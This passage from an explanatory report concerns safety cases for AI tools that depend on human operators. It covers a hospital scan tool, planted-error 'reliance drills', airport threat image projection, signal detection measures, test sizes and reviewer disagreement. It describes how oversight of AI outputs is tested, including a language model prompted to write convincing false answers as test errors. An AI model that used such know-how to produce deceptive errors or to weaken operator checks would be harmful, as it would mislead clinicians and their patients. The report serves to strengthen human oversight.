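Poorer areas could permanently receive a lower standard of care, justified as better than nothing. Habli and colleagues want a safety case to show that the benefits and remaining risks are fairly distributed, that no group bears risks without benefits, and that the AI doesn't entrench existing inequalities. A remote clinic could temporarily meet a lower minimum catch rate if its safety case gave the reason and set a date for reconsidering it.

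### When a system spreads beyond its first users

The first people to use a new tool are often specialists who helped to choose or test it. Suppose the hospital's software starts in a department where every doctor is very experienced. At an AI error rate of 5%, about 27 errors per 1,000 scans get through. This rises to about 31 when the rest of the hospital adopts the software and beginners read 30% of the scans. At a clinic staffed only by beginners, it would be about 40. The original safety case no longer describes the people using the software, even though the software is the same and no doctor has become less skilled.

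Barrett's team found that Google DeepMind's safety case covered "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model or whether that included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state how long it remains valid, and they say Google DeepMind's should have explained what behaviour would invalidate it. If a safety case relies on operators, a change of operators should also invalidate it.

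### A model claim for a hospital tool

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists a type of claim in which a system is safe only under stated constraints. This form suits a tool whose safety depends on its users. Here is an example for software that looks for bleeding on head scans, with invented numbers:

*When authorised doctors at this hospital use version 3 of the software on adult head scans, the final result is wrong on no more than 4% of scans.*

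| Part of the claim | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who may use it | Radiologists and emergency doctors who have passed the hospital's test on version 3. The login enforces this. |
| Minimum performance | On every shift, doctors catch at least 60% of the bleeds the software misses and at least 60% of its false alarms. They replace no more than 2% of its correct results with wrong ones. |
| Evidence | A check on the hospital's own scans, in which the software was wrong on no more than 5%, and test results for each shift from the past three months. |
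| When the claim lapses | The hospital changes the software version or scanner, or extends use to another department, site or patient group. The software's error rate exceeds 5%. A shift's results fall below the minimum or are more than three months old. |
| Fallback | The duty radiologist switches the software off for the affected shifts, and a radiologist reads every scan without it. |

The 4% limit follows from the team-error formula. The doctors miss at most 40% of the software's errors and wrongly overrule at most 2% of its correct results, so the team's error rate is at most 5% × 40% + 95% × 2%, or 3.9%. The claim sets separate minimums for catching missed bleeds and dismissing false alarms because otherwise a doctor could make up for poor performance on missed bleeds, which are usually much more dangerous, by being good at dismissing false alarms. The three-month limit is cautious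 because the Polish endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell within three months of AI being introduced.

The hospital also has to check that the fallback is possible and safe. If it hired fewer radiologists because the software saved time, there may be nobody to read the scans when the software is off. A tired radiologist working alone might also be wrong on more than 4% of scans, so switching the software off could make patients less safe.

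Naming the person who acts is also important. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording overseers' skills, authority and responsibilities, including when they should intervene and whom they should alert. When they applied it to an AI used in hiring, they found a risk of diffused responsibility between the two people assigned to oversight.

Even a well-written claim can become mere paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this danger and the lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. They recommend updating a safety case with new evidence of how the system performs in use. For this hospital, that would mean acting on a poor test result from the night shift as soon as it came in.

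### Engineers who draft safety cases with AI

The engineers who write a safety case may use AI themselves, which makes them operators too. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI's draft can keep engineers from thinking of hazards it omits. Suppose an AI drafts a hazard analysis for a robot that helps elderly people at home. The draft lists collisions and mechanical faults but not the ways someone with dementia might misunderstand the robot. An engineer who starts from this draft may check the listed hazards carefully and never consider the missing ones.

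Siddique proposes four reasons for this. The draft shapes what the engineer counts as a hazard. Checking the draft takes time that the engineer could have spent looking for other hazards. An engineer who thinks of a new hazard may discard it because the AI didn't mention it. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule.

In Siddique's example, an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI would find 65%. If the AI goes first, the four effects reduce the engineer's chance of finding each hazard it missed:

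0.8 (framing) × 0.3 (effort left for searching) × 0.7 (new hazards kept) × 0.6 (time left) × 0.85 = about 0.09

The engineer therefore finds only 9% of the hazards that the AI missed, which were 35% of the total. Together they find 68% of all hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer finishes a list first and then asks the AI for additions, they find about 90% in the model.

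This result is theoretical. Siddique chose the numbers as plausible illustrations and calls for studies to measure them. The comparison is also uneven, because the engineer loses 40% of the time when the AI goes first but none when the engineer does. With full time in both cases, the formulas give 70% when the AI goes first and 90% when the engineer does. With the same 40% cut in both, they give 68% and about 67%, so having the engineer go first has no advantage if managers take away the time needed to do it properly.

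The idea is plausible, though, because experienced breast screening readers found fewer cancers when their AI had failed to mark them. An AI drafting the hospital's claim might list new scanners and software updates as reasons the claim would lapse, but omit a change in the night rota because nobody had told the AI that beginners sometimes work alone. An engineer who had first asked the night staff how they work would be more likely to notice the omission.

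## How can a deployment measure its operators' skill?

Suppose a hospital's safety case relies on doctors to catch at least 60% of an AI's errors. The hospital can't tell from its ordinary records whether they do. When a doctor approves a wrong result, nobody may notice for months, and when she overrules a right one, the record shows only that she disagreed with the software. To measure her skill, the hospital has to give her some outputs it already knows are right or wrong.

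### Titles, self-ratings and approval rates

Job titles and years of service are easy to look up, but even very experienced operators can miss many of an AI's errors. A title also doesn't show how much someone has used a particular tool.

Self-ratings are no more reliable, because people can't report lapses they haven't noticed. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how well people think they oversee an agent, what they do to oversee it, and whether this works. In a preliminary study with 12 people, they found that users had accepted plausible outputs without checking them thoroughly and realised this only in retrospect.

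To measure how well a doctor reviews AI outputs, a hospital needs to know which outputs were wrong, not just the doctor's approval rate. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong, and two doctors each review all of them. One doctor rejects only the 50 wrong results. The other approves all 50 wrong results and rejects 50 correct ones. Both have an approval rate of 95%.

### How a planted-error test works

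In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a way for an organisation to run planted-error tests, which they call reliance drills, during normal work. They did not run any drills.

The hospital first has to choose the errors. The most realistic are mistakes the software has made, which the hospital can find by running the software on old scans whose diagnoses it later confirmed. If there are too few of these, the hospital can invent some. Hunter and colleagues told a language model, GPT-4o mini, to give a convincing false answer to an exam question about a heart sound, and it named the wrong heart condition. Producing errors this way takes little work, but they may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes the model makes by itself.

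The errors also have to matter, because a doctor who ignores a trivial one has not necessarily failed the test. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 reviewers with various medical backgrounds judged whether errors inserted into medical text could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. They all agreed that wrong drug doses could, but disagreed much more about some subtler changes.

Planting both large and small errors in an AI's output gives a more complete measure of operators' skill. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so a test that used only large errors would have made them look much more vigilant.

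The hospital then mixes the errors with correct outputs. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, recommends pairing each altered case with a sound one that differs in only one fact, so that nothing else can explain a difference in the response. For example, two versions of a head-scan report might be identical except that one omits a bleed. The same doctor shouldn't see both, because comparing them would reveal the error.

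A test of operators' skill should use the same instructions as normal work. When Lavinda neutrally asked a chatbot to evaluate chemistry results, it identified three of five altered details. It identified the other two after she wrote that a teaching assistant had said something was wrong. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a particular scan contains an error will probably look harder than usual.

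Before the test starts, the hospital must make sure a planted error can't affect anyone's care. In one of Hunter and colleagues' examples, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients and occasionally inserts a medical mistake. If the doctor tries to send the email, the system blocks it. For a test that uses scans, the hospital could put a former patient's images in the queue and keep the resulting report out of all medical records.

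Scoring has to cover both the catch rate and the harmful override rate. Recording whether the doctor noticed each error is also useful, since people can notice a problem and fail to fix it. Lavinda's chatbot did the same when it identified that a quantity had the wrong unit but kept a conclusion that depended on the mistake.

Finally, the doctor learns which outputs the hospital planted and how she responded to them. Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with a simple warning for people who miss errors and offering a course to those who keep missing them. They suggest changing the procedure or removing the AI if many people miss the same errors.

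To find out why someone missed an error, the hospital also needs to know how that person performs on similar cases without AI. Hunter and colleagues count a person as over-reliant only if that person would have done better alone.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have run a form of planted-error test for many years. Baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded X-ray of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. Like people who check an AI's answers, these screeners have to notice rare and dangerous exceptions during routine work.

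A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projection. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further. The system records the share of projected items that each screener detects. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, EU rules require screeners who detect less than a minimum share to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

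*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether threat image projection scores are a good measure of screeners' skill. The study analysed about 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years.

They first measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. The rest is luck, such as being shown easier images. They cite a reliability of 0.7 as enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener. In the first six months, scores reached 0.7 with 93 projections per screener and 0.8 with 159.

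The researchers found that a standard formula predicted accurately how reliability grows with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *r* and becomes *k* times as long:

new reliability = *k* × *r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises it to 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82.

By the last six months, screeners needed 189 projections to reach 0.7. They were detecting more of the items, so most scores were close to the maximum, which made screeners harder to tell apart. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

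The researchers checked whether the scores predicted detection of real items by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners detected 79% of these items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of detection, which would raise a 79% chance to roughly 85%.

The scores therefore help identify better screeners, but they don't show what share of real threats a screener will find. Detection rates were higher for projections than in the covert tests. One reason may be that many projections look wrong. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated a sample of images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Buser and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found a moderate correlation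 between projection scores and covert test results in one dataset but none in another.

The comparison with covert tests is the part most worth copying in a hospital. The hospital could use cases where later evidence reveals the right answer to check whether doctors who catch more planted errors also catch more of the software's real ones. Without this check, the hospital might reward doctors for recognising its test cases.

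The airport's data also lack usable figures for false alarms, because screeners stop many bags for reasons other than a suspected threat, such as oversized bottles of liquid. A screener could therefore earn a high score by treating every bag as suspicious.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory separates an operator's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones from her general readiness to reject them. It assumes that every output makes the operator suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs usually arouse more suspicion than right ones, but not always, and the operator rejects any output that exceeds her personal threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and right outputs arouse, measured in standard deviations:

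d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84, 60% into 0.25 and 10% into −1.28. The table applies the formula to two invented operators. Each reviews 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong outputs rejected | 80% | 80% |
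| Share of right outputs rejected | 10% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.1 | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.6 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Right outputs rejected | 95 | 570 |

A test that counted only rejected errors would score Clara and David equally. But Clara rejects only 10% of right outputs. If David relaxed his threshold for rejecting outputs until he matched that rate, he would reject only 24% of wrong ones. A warning to be more careful might move his threshold without improving his ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

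In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the extra information lowered both the catch rate and the harmful override rate. The formula gives a d′ of about 0.3 for the group averages with or without that information, so the information seems to have changed people's threshold rather than their sensitivity.

Sensitivity (d′) can't replace the two rates it is calculated from in a safety case. An operator with a d′ of 2.1 could still approve nearly everything if her threshold for rejecting were very high. The formula also counts only rejections, so it doesn't measure whether the results were right.

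The choice of what to record can change the result too. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). Someone who looked only at revisions might have concluded that the experts could hardly tell the AI's correct ratings from its errors.

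### How many planted errors are enough?

A doctor who catches five planted errors out of five may have been lucky. If her true catch rate were 80%, she would catch all five about a third of the time. To support a claim that her rate is at least 80%, the test needs enough planted errors that a doctor with an 80% rate would rarely score as well as she did.

Her chance of catching *n* errors in a row would be 0.8ⁿ, which is 5.5% for 13 errors and 4.4% for 14. So she has to catch 14 out of 14 to support the claim with 95% confidence. If she misses one, she needs a longer test. The table shows how many planted errors the test must contain.

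| Minimum catch rate to support | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |

Many good operators fail short tests. A doctor whose true catch rate is 90% has only a 23% chance of catching all 14 planted errors in a test. With 30 planted errors and two misses allowed, her chance of passing rises to 41%. The hospital has to fix the length of the test beforehand, because extending it until someone passes makes a lucky pass more likely. It also has to limit retakes, because someone with a true catch rate of 80% would have about a 36% chance of passing the 14-error test at least once in ten attempts.

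Showing that an operator rarely overrules correct results takes even more evidence. A doctor would have to review 149 correct results from the software without overruling any to support a claim that she overrules no more than 2% of them. Many of these results could come from her ordinary work, if later evidence confirms that the software was right.

Collecting enough planted errors during normal work can take a long time. Hunter and colleagues suggest altering about one email in a thousand. A doctor who sends 50 a day would need 280 working days to see 14 planted errors, and by then her skill or the AI could have changed. At one email in 50, she would see them in 14 working days.

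But planting errors more often makes the test less realistic. Buser and colleagues note that people detect rare targets less often than common ones, which is one reason airports project extra threats. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, the doctor may be more alert during the test than usual, and her measured catch rate will be too high.

By pooling doctors' results, a hospital can estimate the catch rate of a whole shift sooner than that of any one doctor. If fourteen doctors each catch a different planted error, the hospital has some evidence about the shift but almost none about any individual doctor. If they all catch the same error, the hospital has learned mainly that this error is easy to spot.

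### What activity logs can show

Most AI tools already log what their users do, and many organisations will be tempted to estimate skill from these logs, but there is little research on how to do this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes that most empirical studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

Review time is hard to interpret as a measure of operators' skill. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave people a new display that showed a task's requirements and an agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A manager who saw only the review times might have concluded either that the reviewers had become more skilled or that they had stopped checking properly.

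How operators copy text may be more informative. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes people who used a chatbot to plan a trip. Those who relied on it too much typically copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often taking whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. But an expert who has already checked the text could show the same pattern as the first group, because copying a correct answer is efficient.

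The studies of coding agents showed that corrections, interruptions and a model's ratings of expertise have similar problems. The table lists checks an organisation could run on each measure before relying on it.

| Measure | Why it can mislead | How to validate it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | An expert may recognise a sound result quickly, while a confused novice takes longer | Compare catch rates for fast and slow reviews of similar cases |
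| Corrections | A worse AI or a fussier operator leads to more of them | Have someone check whether the corrections were right and what the operator missed |
| Interruptions | They depend on the difficulty of the work and the permission settings | Plant dangerous actions in similar tasks with the same settings |
| Expertise rated by a model | The model may give credit for confident wording or a successful outcome | Compare ratings from some sessions with catch rates in others |

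Even an unvalidated log can help to decide whom to test first. If a doctor approves a ten-page report after two seconds, she can't have read it. Leaving the report open for ten minutes doesn't show that she read it, though, because she may have been doing something else.

### When reviewers disagree about errors

All these tests need an answer key, and qualified people may disagree about what belongs in it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026), a study of clinical AI, describes a pilot in which ten reviewers judged the same 50 decisions about heart patients. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

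| Question about the AI's decision | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Did it contain an error? | 0.28 |
| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 |
| Was it clinically unacceptable? | 0.04 |

The paper describes the ten reviewers as having "clinical backgrounds" and distinguishes them from three senior physicians who settled the widest disagreements in the main study. The pilot therefore doesn't show how well experienced cardiologists would agree. Chen and colleagues say future work should examine how disagreement varies with specialty and seniority.

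The choice of decisions may also have lowered the figures, because an AI judge had already flagged all 50 as errors and kappa can be low when most cases are alike. If two reviewers each answered "yes" 80% of the time, for example, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean they agreed on about 77%. If they each answered "yes" half the time, the same kappa would mean they agreed on 64%.

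An answer key written by an AI may be unreliable. In the main study, clinicians reviewed 150 decisions that the AI judge had flagged and confirmed an error in only 84.

Some answers used to score operators are harder to dispute than others. In the main study, reviewers agreed much more on whether a final diagnosis was acceptable than on whether the decisions leading to it were valid or potentially harmful. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about how long a doctor could wait before ordering a test, but they have less room to disagree about a bleed that surgeons later confirmed.

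Human reviewers can also miss errors when they write the answer key. *One note in three* (2026) cites a software vendor's study in which unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes, while an automated reviewer reported them in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged notes that had none. If clinicians like these wrote the answer key, an operator could lose marks for spotting a real error that the clinicians had missed.

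As a safeguard, a hospital could have several specialists judge each case separately and use only the cases on which they agree. But the errors that all the specialists recognise may also be the easiest for operators to catch, so leaving out disputed cases will probably make operators look more skilled than they are. The hospital could report results on disputed cases separately, without counting them as passes or failures.

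### Risks to patients and staff

A planted error can hurt someone if it reaches a real decision or delays one. Hunter and colleagues suggest scheduling drills to avoid emergencies and letting some doctors suspend them. This protects patients, but a hospital that tests only during quiet periods will learn little about how doctors perform when they are busiest. To test that, it could use a simulator to recreate a crowded night shift. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow tests only in a separate training environment.

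Tests can also change how people treat the AI. Someone who keeps finding planted errors may begin to reject good advice. Hunter and colleagues recommend discussing the results partly to prevent this. They also warn that people might switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

Another danger is that people may come to expect a test. Buser and colleagues report a concern that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that the suspicious item was not a projection. Similarly, a doctor who has caught many planted errors might assume a strange result is another test and be slow to act on a real problem.

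Staff may object to secret monitoring, and Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that people could become anxious if they might be tricked at any moment. An employer can tell staff that it tests them, what it records and who will see the results, without announcing when each test will happen. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but a hospital that disciplined doctors over a handful of planted errors would punish some of them for bad luck.

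### Entry tests and retesting

New operators can take a planted-error test before they get access to the AI. Since the test doesn't involve current patients, the hospital can include many errors in one session. It can also have doctors read some cases with the AI and others without it, to find out whether they lack knowledge or defer to the AI too readily. But people may be more careful in an exam than on their hundredth scan of the week, so those who pass still need to be tested during normal work.

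A deployment can decide an operator's access task by task. A doctor who passes a test on adult head scans has not shown that she can check the software's work on children's head scans. A company could let any programmer approve an agent's changes to a test website, but require programmers to pass a separate test before approving changes to a customer database. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, so a company that relies on such approvals has good reason to test its own staff.

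After a model update, an old test may contain errors that the new version no longer makes. The hospital can run the new version on a fixed collection of old scans, find its mistakes and use them to retest some doctors before everyone switches. Running the same scans regularly may also reveal updates that the supplier made without notice. Even without an update, test results can become out of date if operators lose skill while relying on the AI. Each retest needs cases the doctors haven't seen, or they will remember the answers.

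To monitor shifts separately, the hospital needs to plant enough errors on each one. Suppose it wants to show every three months that each of three shifts catches at least 60% of missed bleeds and at least 60% of false alarms. If it allows each shift two misses in each category, it needs 14 errors of each kind per shift, or 84 in total. A shift that actually catches 80% of missed bleeds would still fail that part of the test more than half the time, so a large hospital should use more.

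A small clinic may have too few scans to hide enough test errors among them. It could instead test its staff in a single simulated session, or share test cases with other clinics that use the same software. Sharing cases would save work, but another clinic's results would not show how well the small clinic's own staff catch errors.
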